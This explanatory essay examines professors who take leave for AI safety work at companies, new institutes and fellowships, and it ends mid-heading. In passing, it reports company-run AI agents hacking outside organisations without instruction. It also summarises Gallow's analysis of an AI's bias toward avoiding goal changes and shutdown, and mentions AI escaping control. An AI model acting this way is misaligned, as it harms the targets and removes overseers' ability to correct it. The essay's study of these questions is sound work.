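Bowman joined NYU in 2016, straight from a PhD at Stanford. Much of his early work was building large datasets for training and testing programs that judge how one sentence relates to another. By 2022 he had begun to move into alignment. That May he advertised for colleagues on a forum for alignment researchers, in *NYU is hiring alignment-interested researchers!*. He planned to set up a research centre at NYU for experimental work on large language models, and Open Philanthropy was paying for its first project. He warned applicants that he would be a less hands-on mentor in the coming year than in future years because he would also have a visiting position at Anthropic, so the first few recruits had to be fairly independent.

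In the post on NYU's website that introduced the new group, Bowman wrote that he was worried because language models were improving faster than he or professional forecasters had predicted, and some of the progress was accidental. GPT-3, for example, was good at reasoning step by step, although its developers had not designed it for that. He thought a system could become dangerous if it was competent enough and people could not reliably audit or supervise its reasoning. He found it plausible that existing trends would lead to that level of competence, and likely that people would lack reliable oversight by default. He concluded that alignment research was the obvious way for people with his background in language technology to help.

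About a dozen researchers joined the group at the start. Bowman recommended Anthropic and OpenAI, among others, to readers who wanted a job in alignment. He conceded that some of these places were plausibly doing some of the most dangerous work in the field, but argued that if they were hiring people to work on safety, it was worth making sure those people succeeded. This argument is sound if the companies would build powerful systems with or without him. It is weaker if a respected professor's presence helps a company attract staff, investors or political goodwill and so move faster. His own case doesn't show which effect is larger.

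At first Bowman clearly meant to return to NYU. In February 2023 Potts, one of his former doctoral supervisors at Stanford, asked him about his plans for the group in *Podcast episode* (Potts, 2023). Bowman said he was "visiting" Anthropic and hoped to connect alignment researchers with the academics who study language technology and the social effects of AI. He was already talking to people who worked on AI policy, and planned to do more of this "as I'm ending my sabbatical". He was also recruiting for the group around that time. NYU's *Postdoc/Research Scientist Position in Language Model Alignment* invited applications from people who could lead or oversee its projects, starting between March and September 2023.

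His leave then grew longer. An earlier home page of Bowman's dated it "Summer 2022–?" and said that it would run until at least 2025. By then he was spending most of his time leading a research group at Anthropic, and though he still advised research at NYU, he had stopped accepting new students. NYU's *Sam Bowman* put the end of the leave at spring 2025 at the earliest, and NYU's *All Faculty* later extended it to 2025–26. On his current home page Bowman calls it "long-term leave" and says that he led the NYU group from 2022 to 2024. A newer biography for a science nonprofit, Foresight Institute's *Samuel Bowman*, introduces his university work with "When I was active at NYU".

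Bowman now leads a group at Anthropic that studies alignment and AI welfare, with a focus on evaluation, according to MATS's *Sam Bowman*. He is still officially an associate professor at NYU. He has kept that post while working elsewhere for an unusually long time by the standards of the leave rules at Michigan and Simon Fraser.

Bowman's long leave from NYU has no downside for him and gives him a job to return to if he falls out with Anthropic or the company changes direction. The university, however, has a tenured professor who does not teach, and students miss the chance to work with him. NYU may still think this worthwhile, since he would probably have resigned if it had insisted he return after a year or two.

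### Access to models and freedom to publish

Academics who study language models from outside the companies can easily fall behind. Bowman complained that university researchers often based their claims on older systems, or on ones small enough to run on their own computers. Some serious researchers said that language models could not handle the word "not", when ten minutes with OpenAI's best public model would have shown otherwise. Anyone can now pay to use models far better than those of 2022, but outsiders usually can't inspect the internals of the leading companies' models, watch their training or test them months before release.

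How much a researcher gains from being inside a company depends on the work. Duvenaud could hardly have done his job elsewhere, because Anthropic needed the tests for its own models and commitments. Aaronson needed much less from OpenAI. His watermark works as a wrapper around the neural network without touching the inside, which is why he could prove theorems about it, and he could have done that at the university. OpenAI contributed an engineer and the chance to use the result in a product with millions of users, though the company never did so. A theorist considering a similar leave today could test a watermark on a model that anyone can download, so there is less reason to join a company for that kind of research.

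All three stayed in public view. Aaronson signed a nondisclosure agreement and told his readers not to expect proprietary information, but said he would keep blogging his general thoughts about AI safety. Five months into the job, in a lecture to a student club, he could describe the watermark, the prototype and his other ideas, but not what OpenAI's newest systems could do. He posted the transcript two weeks later, in November 2022, shortly before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

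Bowman also kept publishing. His earlier home page lists *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*, which he describes as a slightly opinionated survey. These examples suggest that a company will often let visiting professors publish safety research, which tends to reflect well on the company. They are weaker evidence of how it would treat a finding that embarrassed it or delayed a product, so a professor would be wise to settle that before signing a contract.

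### Pay and the pull to remain

Aaronson did not mention his salary in his announcement, though he had said that money was not his main concern. In a 2022 advertisement, Bowman offered to match industry salaries for the right person, even though some of the jobs were for people who had not yet started a PhD. If a university had to match industry pay to recruit junior researchers, an experienced professor could probably earn much more at a company than at their university.

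Equity can make it harder to leave. Companies often pay staff partly in shares that "vest", meaning that employees own them only after working there for a set time. In September 2026 Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, had resigned over the dangers of AI two months before his equity would have vested. Coxon was not a professor on leave, but a professor whose leave ends shortly before a vesting date could face the same choice, and a few more months at the company could be worth more than years of academic salary.

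Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. His point about credibility also applies to professors. A professor who returns to their university with shares in an AI company, and then advises a government or comments on AI policy, has a financial interest that other people need to know about.

Money probably wasn't Bowman's only reason for staying. At Anthropic he leads a research group, as he did at NYU, and works on the subject he had already chosen. His academic field was also in upheaval. When Potts remarked in early 2023 that it was hard to chart new research directions now that students could try so many ideas on ChatGPT, Bowman said he was very grateful to be on sabbatical that year. He added that some researchers might see the moment as the end of an era, but he saw a great opportunity in it.

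Aaronson had stronger reasons than Bowman to return to his university. He never moved away from Austin, he saw his students throughout, and OpenAI had no place for quantum computing. He kept almost a third of his time for the university, so he had a working research group to return to. Bowman continued to advise at NYU for a while, but once he stopped taking students, he had less to return to each year. This difference shouldn't be given too much weight, though, because Duvenaud also returned to his university, even though he was, much like Bowman, a machine-learning researcher leading a team at Anthropic.

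Aaronson and Bowman each expected to be away for about a year, but both stayed away longer. A department that approves leave at an AI company should therefore treat the return date as an estimate. It can make a return more likely by letting the professor keep some students and a regular day on campus, as Texas did. It should also have someone ready to supervise the professor's students if the professor stays away.

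## Jacob Tsimerman's leave and the new institutes for visiting faculty

Jacob Tsimerman, a number theorist at the University of Toronto, comes from a field further from AI than Aaronson, Duvenaud and Bowman, who were computer scientists before they went to AI companies. On 23 July 2026 he won the Fields Medal, which goes every four years to outstanding mathematicians under 40, and announced that he would work on AI safety at OpenAI. Less than seven weeks later he was scientific director of a new institute that plans to bring other mathematics professors into the field, up to 30 at a time.

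### From number theory to OpenAI

Early accounts differed on whether Tsimerman was giving up his post. Rieger (2026), in *U of T professor Jacob Tsimerman, who won math's highest prize, to join OpenAI*, reported that he was leaving the university, and mathbabe's *AI Skeptics* (2026), a podcast notice on a mathematics blog, said he had decided to leave his professorship. But the podcast TOE introduced him as leaving academia temporarily, and Hemmadi (2026), in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute*, wrote that he had taken leave from Toronto. He therefore probably has a post to return to, though Hemmadi does not say how long the leave will last. Tsimerman had spent the previous academic year at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, so the job at OpenAI extended his absence from Toronto.

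His best-known result is a proof, with Jonathan Pila and Ananth Shankar, of the André–Oort conjecture, which extends a simple idea about curves. A curve may pass through a few points with whole-number coordinates by accident, but if it passes through many, mathematicians suspect that something in its equation explains it. The conjecture makes a similar prediction about higher-dimensional spaces in which certain "special" points represent objects with unusually rich arithmetic. Part of the proof shows that special points come in large collections. Applying the symmetries of a number system to one special point produces others, and Tsimerman's dissertation set out to prove a minimum size for the resulting collection. He combined this with a method of Pila's to prove an important case, but the full proof took more than another decade.

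Tsimerman also used tools from this work in a different area, Hodge theory, where he and two colleagues proved a conjecture from the 1970s. In a profile published on the day of the medal, Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he called it "the golden goose" to bring expertise to an area where it is useful but nobody has used it yet. Alignment could offer him a similar opening, but it would be a bigger change because Hodge theorists already had precise conjectures for him to prove.

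Tsimerman was concerned about AI before he won the medal. He had watched the technology with growing alarm for about a decade, according to Be Giant's *Canada's star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence* (2026). In 2025 he co-wrote *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, which describes several ways all or almost all of humanity could die. In some, people use or misuse AI, and in others, AI escapes human control and acts on its own. He says "all of them" matter to him, but he has chosen to work on the science of superintelligence, AI that surpasses human intelligence.

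Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help work out what a neural network has learned by studying the "pile of numbers" inside it, and can help prove that systems of many AI agents will not act in unintended ways. He told Quanta Magazine that the stakes call for a very high level of assurance, which is a reason to want proofs as well as tests. In the abstract of *AI Safety and Mathematics*, a short talk for the Heidelberg Laureate Forum, he separated this technical problem from security and policy. Even if governments and companies got those right, he wrote, it would still be extremely complicated to direct a superintelligent system to act in ways people would call safe or good.

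None of this requires a job at an AI company, and Aaronson found at OpenAI that he could have done most of his theoretical work at a university. Tsimerman nevertheless told the Toronto Star that a machine-learning lab was the best place for him to work on safety, as Rieger reported. The case for working at a lab is stronger for a theory of AI agents than for a watermark. Around the time of his announcement, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that agents they were running internally had hacked outside organisations without explicit instructions. A mathematician who wants to define the conditions under which agents stay within bounds would learn a great deal from the full records of such an incident, but outsiders see only what the company publishes.

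Within a week of announcing that he was joining OpenAI, Tsimerman welcomed an open letter in which employees of leading AI companies called for the United States to build the means to pause or slow AI development.

### The criticism

Luca Ambrogioni, a professor of machine learning, wrote that the appointment was "like hiring Lionel Messi as project manager". The joke implies that safety work at a company needs only ordinary competence and would waste an exceptional talent. That would be fair if the main problems were engineering and organisation, but Tsimerman thinks the field still lacks the right ideas for making a superintelligence safe. He told Be Giant that mathematicians are extremely comfortable working where nobody yet knows the answer. Aaronson's leave partly supports each side, since he needed only a few months to find a problem that suited his skills, but OpenAI never used the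 solution.

Peter Woit, a mathematician at Columbia, argued that Tsimerman's circumstances were unusual because mathematics has no larger prize left for him to win and AI had made competitive problem solving less attractive. Tsimerman's history fits this reading. He retired from school mathematics competitions after a perfect score at the 2004 International Mathematical Olympiad, reasoning that he could only spoil his record. He also told Quanta Magazine that he had let himself become obsessed with the Fields Medal in the two years before he won it, and had dropped enjoyable side projects to improve his chances. However, he published his paper on human extinction before he knew he had won, so the medal may have made it easier for him to leave but may not be why he wanted to.

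Woit's point limits what other mathematicians can conclude from Tsimerman's case. A Fields medallist can spend a year on a failed alignment project and still have his choice of academic jobs, but an associate professor who has not published for a year might have to explain the gap to a promotion committee.

Some mathematicians objected to describing mathematics as a race. They value proofs for helping people understand something, which they can still do if an AI system reaches the answer first. Tsimerman grants that truth and beauty are there when mathematicians step back, but says that close up, "you just want to win". In May 2026 he wrote on X that many people enjoy mathematics mainly through problem solving and might not want to continue if that disappeared. Both sides may be describing their own motivations accurately. Mathematicians who mostly enjoy understanding a theory have less reason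 than Tsimerman to look for other work. The move was still hard for him, and TOE's introduction describes him as grieving even as he leaves.

### What a mathematician now gives up

Tsimerman told Quanta Magazine that AI would be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. Two months earlier, an OpenAI model had disproved the unit distance conjecture, a 1946 problem about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Tsimerman had tried to solve it himself. By July, a counterexample found with Anthropic's model Fable had also disproved the Jacobian conjecture in three or more dimensions, a long-standing problem in algebra.

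OpenAI then reported that an internal model had produced many significant results, and a group of mathematicians began advising the company on how to release them.

These results weaken one of the main reasons against taking a year away, which is that professors give up the theorems they would have proved in that time. If an AI system would have found the same proofs a year or two later, the professor's absence only delays them by that long. The professor still loses the credit and the pleasure of finding them, but may expect to lose those soon anyway.

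There are also good arguments for staying in mathematics. Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, is among the mathematicians who imagine AI as a powerful assistant that extends what people can do. If that is right, an hour of a mathematician's time may now produce more mathematics, so leaving would mean giving up more. A mathematician who thinks people have only a few years left to prove important theorems might also want to spend those years on mathematics.

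Tsimerman's forecast is also a problem for his own plan. An AI system that outperforms mathematicians at mathematics would presumably outperform them at the mathematics of alignment, so a professor might retrain for a field where AI is about to overtake them too. The best answer is that people need some theory of how to supervise very capable systems before they rely on those systems, and that AI cannot decide for them what they would count as safe. AI could still do much of the proving. On this view, mathematicians would contribute mostly by choosing definitions and asking the right questions, and someone whose main strength is solving problems that others have posed might be less useful.

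Tsimerman has also stopped taking graduate students because he fears that a student who starts a conventional project now could be preparing for a career that will not exist. Bowman's ties to NYU weakened after he stopped taking students too. Even if Tsimerman keeps his professorship for as long as Toronto allows, his former line of research may no longer exist when he wants to return to it.

For mathematicians without a Fields Medal, a lot depends on whether departments change what they reward. In October 2026, 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) to discuss this. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) urged universities to change their incentives because the relative value of different kinds of scholarly work is changing quickly. It also recommended lasting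 partnerships between universities, companies and government agencies, with AI safety among their aims. A department that followed this advice could count a semester of alignment research in a promotion case. But the recommendations are not binding, so a young mathematician would be wise to ask the department before relying on them.

AI is also giving mathematicians other work that competes with alignment for their time. The Simons Foundation (2026), a large private funder of mathematics, announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians navigate the rise of AI. The mathematicians advising OpenAI on its results formed the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), whose nine members include Timothy Gowers and Edward Witten. According to AGMAI, OpenAI first approached some of them about setting up an external advisory board, and they chose to create an independent,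 unpaid group that can advise any AI company. Members can influence a company without taking leave from their jobs, but they have no power over its decisions, and they focus on AI's effect on mathematics rather than on alignment.

### MAISI: a semester for mathematics faculty

The Mathematical AI Safety Institute (MAISI), which Tsimerman co-founded and announced in early September 2026, would make it much easier for a mathematician to try alignment. Hemmadi reported that it will bring up to 30 mathematics faculty to the San Francisco Bay Area for a semester, to learn from and work with the people developing the most advanced models. Coefficient Giving is providing an initial US$10 million. The first full research semester begins in January 2027.

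It is unclear whether Tsimerman still works at OpenAI. Hemmadi mentions both his leave to work there and his new directorship, but doesn't say whether one replaced the other. Be Giant says only that he is shifting his focus to the institute. He may have left OpenAI after a few weeks, or he may be splitting his time between the company and the institute, as Aaronson did between OpenAI and his university. Be Giant describes MAISI as unaffiliated with any larger institution or company. If its scientific director were also an OpenAI employee, visitors would need to know whether he was free to criticise the company and how he kept its confidential work separate from theirs.

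The institute's location fits his earlier argument for working at a lab. Visitors will be near several AI companies and many safety organisations, but will not have to sign an employment contract with any of them. They will probably have less access to unreleased models than employees. Conversations with the engineers may be enough for someone still learning what the open problems are.

MAISI will run much like a university mathematics department. It plans learning seminars on existing theory, research seminars on new work, working groups and guest lectures. Tsimerman wants newcomers to learn quickly what others have already done. A professor at MAISI will have colleagues who are learning the same subject, which a course buyout doesn't provide, and will have far more time. Petersen's release from one course gave him about 90 hours in a semester, while fifteen weeks of full-time work come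 to about 600.

An earlier event in Australia suggests that there is demand. The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a six-week programme on the mathematics of AI safety in November and December 2025. Its announcement, *Focus Period, 'Mathematical Science of AI Safety'*, said that many mathematicians want to contribute but lack a clear way in. MAISI's semester is more than twice as long, which gives participants a better chance of starting their own research after the introductory reading but makes it harder to fit around a job and a family.

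Neither Hemmadi nor Be Giant gives the pay, housing arrangements or eligibility rules for visitors, or names any of the first participants. As a rough estimate, if MAISI spent $100,000 on each of 30 visitors for housing, travel and part of their salaries, a semester would cost $3 million and the initial grant would last about three semesters, not counting staff and offices. The grant would last longer if MAISI chose professors who already have paid leave. A tenured professor from Columbia or Michigan on a half-year sabbatical, for example, might need only housing and travel. For someone who had recently taken a sabbatical, MAISI would have to replace their salary or pay their university to release them from teaching.

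Universities usually settle their teaching and leave well in advance, but MAISI announced its plans only about four months before its first semester starts. The first visitors may therefore be mostly people who already had leave planned for the spring or whose departments were unusually flexible. If so, the first semester will show what MAISI can teach mathematicians, but it won't be a good guide to how many would come with a year's notice.

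MAISI will bypass academic peer review when speed requires it and publish through lecture notes, blogs and other informal formats. Tsimerman regards the work as a race against AI's growing capabilities, and says the institute would be thrilled if somebody else solved the problem of safe superintelligence before it opened. Mathematicians already share results before journals accept them, but bypassing peer review makes it more important to find errors in other ways, since a mistaken proof that a system is safe could do real harm if a developer relied on it.

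Proof assistants, which are programs that check every step of a formal argument, could catch many such errors. Harvard CMSA recommends formal proof as a supplement to ordinary mathematical practice. However, proof assistants cannot check whether a theorem establishes the property researchers care about. For example, a correct proof that an AI system satisfies a certain condition is of little use if a dangerous system could also satisfy it.

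Informal publication also affects the visitors' careers. Tsimerman's career is secure enough for him to say that MAISI is not interested in credit at all, but a professor hoping for promotion may need a journal article to show for the semester, and would benefit from agreeing with collaborators at the start whether to write one. Harvard CMSA wants the profession to recognise more formats, including databases, interactive work and exposition, which would help if departments did so.

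A full group of thirty people working for half a year would add only 15 person-years to the few thousand that Lau and Irving estimate have gone into alignment so far. MAISI's effect will depend more on whether some of its visitors find a new approach, or keep working on alignment with their students and colleagues after they go home.

### RESI: cryptographers and safety by design

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI), a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, has a similar interest in mathematics but a more specific idea of how to use it. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Adam Tauman Kalai. Goldwasser won the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour, and co-invented zero-knowledge proofs, which let one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Vaikuntanathan is also a cryptographer, and he and Goldwasser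 both worked on the hidden backdoor that Aaronson wanted to turn into an off switch. Kalai works on AI safety and ethics.

RESI aims to do for AI safety what cryptographers did for secret communication. People used to design ciphers, wait for someone to break them, and then patch them. Modern cryptography began when researchers defined security precisely and built systems that met the definition under stated mathematical assumptions. Goldwasser helped develop one such definition, in which an attacker chooses two messages, receives an encrypted version of one of them picked by a coin toss, and guesses which one it was. The encryption is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can guess correctly with a probability noticeably above 1/2. This definition replaces the vague goal that nobody should be able to read the message with a claim that a mathematician can prove or refute.

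AI developers today mostly look for failures by testing. RESI considers this crucial, but testing cannot rule out a whole class of failures, so RESI also wants safety properties that designers specify in advance and can analyse before they deploy a system. It plans to study composition too, or whether a guarantee about one component still holds when designers connect it to other models, tools, people and institutions. For example, two models that are each safe alone could cause harm together if each relied on the other to catch mistakes. This work is close to Tsimerman's interest in systems of many agents.

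One weakness of the analogy with cryptography is that cryptographers could say what they wanted to prevent, while nobody has a mathematical definition of an AI system being good to people, as Aaronson found when Ilya Sutskever asked him for one. RESI replies that definitions and constructions develop together, since a new protocol may reveal the right concept and an impossibility proof may show researchers that they have to reformulate the problem. That reasonably describes how cryptography developed, but it does not show that alignment will develop the same way. The approach looks most promising for narrow properties, such as whether a weaker system can verify a stronger one's answer to a well-defined question.

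RESI will organise its research in working groups, whose leaders decide how each one runs. Possible subjects include verification, incentives, and cryptographic and legal mechanisms for superintelligence, and RESI wants economists and lawyers as well as mathematicians and computer scientists. It promises an active visitor programme and expects regular visitors to keep it connected to AI companies, so some places may go to company researchers. The terms for visiting professors, including pay and length of stay, are unclear. Professors on unpaid leave would probably need a stipend, unlike those on full-salary sabbatical.

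Kalai left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to start RESI. Co-founders Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan have long taught at MIT, which is also in Cambridge, so they could direct RESI without moving or resigning, though it is not clear how much of their university work they will keep. Like MAISI, RESI prefers circulating ideas early to being first to publish. It also says it will help junior researchers get credit and advance their careers, since they would otherwise lose the most under this policy.

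Neither institute has produced outcomes yet. MAISI has not held its first semester, and RESI has not chosen the topics and leaders of its working groups. Companies can also decline to use RESI's methods even if they work, as happened with Aaronson's watermark. RESI argues that companies will have a reason to adopt its designs, because safety concerns already delay the release of new models and a system with stronger guarantees would be easier to release. This argument is plausible where regulators or customers insist on evidence of safety, but much weaker if ordinary tests are enough to satisfy them.

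## The Center for AI Safety's fellowship for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit in San Francisco, has run a programme much like the one MAISI plans, but for philosophers. In 2023 it brought roughly a dozen of them to the city for seven months to work on conceptual problems in AI safety. At least four already held faculty or senior research posts: Simon Goldstein, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, J. Dmitri Gallow and Nathaniel Sharadin. The Long-Term Future Fund later supported Sharadin's teaching in Hong Kong.

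### Terms and participants

In *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks (2022) offered each fellow $60,000 and a housing stipend for a programme running from January to August 2023. They intended the programme for PhD students and postdocs, and promised to cover student fees as well. But *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*, a collection of the fellows' drafts, also lists professors among the people the programme supported.

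The other fellows included Frank Hong, who had just finished a PhD at the University of Southern California, and William D'Alessandro, a postdoc in Munich. Mixing younger philosophers with professors probably helped the younger ones more, since they could co-write papers with people who already knew how to publish.

CAIS recruited philosophers because AI safety's concepts were still vague, and philosophers are used to working with such concepts. For example, Goldstein helped write a survey of deceptive AI systems that defined deception as systematically causing false beliefs. Researchers can apply that definition without first settling whether an AI system intends anything.

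According to the Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023*, the programme had thirteen guest speakers. Most were philosophers, such as Peter Railton and Hilary Greaves, but four were AI researchers, including Victoria Krakovna and Rohin Shah of DeepMind. The fellows also posted drafts on the Alignment Forum, a website where alignment researchers discuss their work, to get criticism from people outside philosophy before submitting to a journal.

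Open Philanthropy gave CAIS $1,433,000 for the fellowship, a workshop on making AI systems robust to attack, and prizes for safety competitions. Twelve stipends of $60,000 come to $720,000, about half the grant. The rest had to cover housing, speakers and staff, as well as the workshop and prizes.

CAIS does not say what kind of leave the four faculty fellows took. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein gave their university titles on papers they posted during the fellowship, so neither had resigned. Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, and on the American academic calendar he would have missed only one semester of teaching by being away from January to August. Goldstein and Gallow worked at the Dianoia Institute of Philosophy, part of the Australian Catholic University. Gallow's post was a research fellowship, so he probably had few classes to give up. Sharadin was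 an assistant professor at the University of Hong Kong. His teaching grant came too late to have paid for most of his time in San Francisco.

The stipend came to about $8,600 a month, which would have replaced much of an assistant professor's salary. But the fellowship was full-time, and in the comments on *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety*, the organisers told a prospective applicant that fellows would have to do any unrelated research in their free time. Aaronson, by contrast, kept part of his week for his university. The rule was probably less of a burden for the philosophers than it would have been for him, since they had no laboratories or large research groups to run.

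### What the fellows produced

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) counted 18 papers from the fellowship on its 2023 page, 21 at the end of that year in *AISN #28* (2023), a newsletter reviewing its work, and more than 25 on a page from 2026. Some of these were drafts when CAIS first counted them, but several soon appeared in journals. Sharadin published "Predicting and Preferring" in *Inquiry*, and Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued in *AI & Society* that "language agents", which use a language model to reason about how to achieve their goals, reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe.

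The philosophers wrote articles for journals that their departments already read, which made time away less risky for their careers. This was especially useful to an assistant professor like Kirk-Giannini, who still had to earn tenure. A mathematician at MAISI, by comparison, may come home with lecture notes.

Kirk-Giannini and Dan Hendrycks, the director of CAIS, also edited a special issue of *Philosophical Studies*, a leading journal, on AI safety. It received more than 30 submissions, so well over a dozen papers probably came from philosophers outside the fellowship. The fellows started two books and three workshops at philosophy conferences. CAIS also lists Sharadin's AI Impacts Workshop in Hong Kong among the fellowship's news.

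### Gallow's test of instrumental convergence

Gallow's paper shows how a philosopher could use existing skills in AI alignment. It concerns "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals will seek some of the same means to achieve them, such as survival, resources and protection from having their goals changed. Nick Bostrom used this idea to argue that a superintelligent AI would by default cause an existential catastrophe.

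Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* begins by distinguishing the claim that resources would be useful to an AI system if it had them from the claim that it would be rational for the system to pursue them. The second does not follow from the first. Being a billionaire would help Gallow get many things he wants, but he is not trying to become one, because the attempt would take too much time and probably fail.

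He then uses decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, to test the second claim. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose desires nobody knows. D(W) measures how well each outcome W would satisfy her. The expected utility of an act A is the sum of P_A(W) × D(W) over all outcomes, where P_A(W) is the probability that A leads to W. Sia chooses the act with the highest expected utility.

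Gallow treats Sia's desires as random. Every outcome has the same expected score, scores are as likely to fall a given distance above the average as below it, and the score of one outcome gives no information about the score of another. In a single choice between acts A and B, the difference in expected utility is the sum of (P_A(W) − P_B(W)) × D(W) over all outcomes W. This sum is as likely to be positive as negative, so Sia is equally likely to prefer either act. If she had to choose between shutting down and staying on, with no later choices to make, she would stay on only half the time.

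When Sia has three or more options, she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance. The expected utility of a gamble is an average over many outcomes, so high and low scores tend to cancel out, and the gamble is less likely to be her favourite. Suppose one act has a certain outcome and two others each have ten equally likely outcomes, with no outcome in common. If the scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia picks the certain act about 43% of the time, compared with 33% without the bias.

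Gallow finds two more biases in decisions with several steps. Sia tends to avoid having her desires changed, as Bostrom predicted. She also leans towards early choices that give her more choices later, because more of her possible plans begin that way. But those choices can leave more to chance, which works against this bias. Gallow told a reader who raised a particular case that he had no idea which effect would be stronger. He finds no general bias in Sia towards acquiring resources, developing technology or improving her own intelligence, and concludes that the biases he did find support Bostrom's prediction of catastrophe weakly at best.

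The result depends heavily on what "random" means. In Gallow's model, knowing that Sia loves a world with a million paperclips doesn't help predict whether she would like a world with a million and one. But most goals people can think of concern features that many outcomes share, and resources often help bring those features about. Another reader objected that his models left out the actions Bostrom had in mind, such as acquiring resources. Gallow answered that he was trying to prove results about every decision Sia could face, not about one example. He agreed that his way of assigning probabilities to desires was open to challenge, but asked critics which alternative they would use.

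His paper is therefore strongest against people who predict catastrophe while claiming to know nothing about what an AI system would want. It is much weaker against arguments that start from how developers train AI systems. A later paper, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025), finds that instrumental convergence predicts behaviour better for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power, which are also the agents people have most reason to worry about.

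Gallow wrote all of this without having to learn machine learning. He already knew the mathematics of rational choice, and he found an important claim in AI safety that nobody had tested in quite that way. He posted a first draft in June 2023, about five months after the fellowship began, and *Philosophical Studies* published the final version in 2024.

### Where the faculty fellows went

Kirk-Giannini returned to Rutgers. In an interview with the university the following year, he said the fellowship had made him increasingly interested in the risks AI systems pose to humans. He had also designed a new course on the philosophy of AI, which covers whether AI systems can think and feel and whether they threaten humanity. He has kept working with people he met in San Francisco. D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed the main approaches to making AI safe,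 including scalable oversight. Rutgers University's *Associate Graduate Faculty Profile* still lists philosophy of language and religion among his interests, alongside AI.

According to Forethought's *Simon Goldstein*, Goldstein worked on philosophical logic before AI, and he now studies which economic and legal institutions would suit a world with advanced AI, including whether AI systems should have rights. He has also changed employer and is now an associate professor at the University of Hong Kong. He is a senior visiting scholar at Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI.

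Goldstein's move had at least one cause unrelated to the fellowship. Leiter Reports' *Goldstein from Dianoia/ACU to Hong Kong* (2023) announced that he would start in January 2024 and described the Dianoia Institute as about to disband. The institute's closure also affected Gallow. A researcher can have the right to return from leave and still find that the university has closed the department in the meantime. The months in San Francisco may have helped Goldstein, since he could apply for jobs with new papers on a subject that universities wanted to hire in.

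AI remains one of Gallow's subjects. MINT, a lab that studies the philosophy of AI, lists him in its profile *J. Dimitri Gallow* as a research affiliate particularly interested in how AI connects with rational choice theory.

Sharadin returned to the University of Hong Kong and kept working on the same problem as Gallow. His paper *Promotionalism, orthogonality, and instrumental convergence* (2024) also appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. Goldstein joined him at the university's AI&Humanity Lab, and the university lists Hong as a postdoc there, which brings three of the 2023 fellows together. The lab is the closest thing to a university AI safety group to come out of the fellowship. CAIS can take only part of the credit, because Sharadin was already at the university and Hong had secured his job before the fellowship ended. Goldstein has since written about AI risk with colleagues including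 Herman Cappelen. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne cite Gallow's result when they discuss how much instrumental convergence shows.

None of the four seems to have dropped AI and gone back entirely to earlier work.

### How much the fellowship changed

So many fellows may have stayed in the field because CAIS chose people who were going to work on AI anyway. Kirk-Giannini became interested in the ethics of AI as a graduate student and taught a course on ethical issues in data science at Rutgers. OpenAI also released ChatGPT about a month before the fellowship began, and many philosophers with no connection to CAIS started writing about AI soon afterwards. CAIS ran only one cohort and has not published a study that compared its fellows with the applicants it turned down. That comparison would have been easy to make because philosophers' publications are public.

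Earlier interest alone still doesn't easily explain some of the changes. Goldstein came from logic. D'Alessandro's recent papers, as listed on his University of Oxford profile, were mostly about mathematical proof and models until 2022, and then turned to language models. The fellowship could explain the timing, but ChatGPT could explain it almost as well. Someone like Kirk-Giannini would probably have written about AI risk eventually, but the fellowship made that happen sooner and with collaborators. That could be worth $60,000 in a field where the technology changes quickly.

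CAIS also campaigns, and in May 2023, midway through the fellowship, it published a statement on the risk of human extinction from AI that hundreds of experts and public figures signed. The philosophers it was paying might have felt pressure to agree. But Gallow criticised one of the best-known arguments for that risk, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argued that a new kind of AI agent would make catastrophe less likely, and CAIS promoted both papers on its own site. Their freedom to disagree is better evidence of the fellowship's quality than the number of papers, which is a poor measure of whether anyone building AI systems has used them.

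### A successor for other disciplines

CAIS has not run the philosophy fellowship again. In 2022 the organisers said they would be excited to repeat it the next year if all went well, but *CAIS Field Building* now lists it as a past project. CAIS has given no reason. It is probably not disappointed with the results, because it still advertises them. Money may have played a part, or CAIS may have decided that philosophers would continue this work without the fellowship and that other disciplines needed the help more.

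The second explanation fits what the Center for AI Safety did next. For summer 2026 it created a similar-sized fellowship in San Francisco for scholars in economics, law and international relations, which it describes as building on the 2023 programme. Fellows receive $25,000 for just under three months, slightly more per month than the philosophers received, but have to pay for their own housing. Applicants do not need previous experience in AI research.

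The new dates, from 1 June to 21 August, suit professors better because many American faculty don't teach in those months and would not need leave. The stay is shorter, however, and CAIS asks for only an interim result by the end. That seems realistic, given that Gallow needed about five months to produce a draft with methods he already knew.

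## Secondment to government: professors at the UK and US AI institutes

A professor on secondment, unlike one on unpaid leave, stays on the university's payroll and in its pension scheme, and the host reimburses the university. Because the employment is continuous, the years away normally count towards seniority. If the host reimburses only part of the salary, the university covers the rest.

Secondment suits governments, which need people who understand advanced AI but pay much less than the companies that build it. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has had professors in senior roles since it began in 2023, and US agencies can borrow professors from universities for up to four years.

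### Gal, Krueger and Summerfield at AISI

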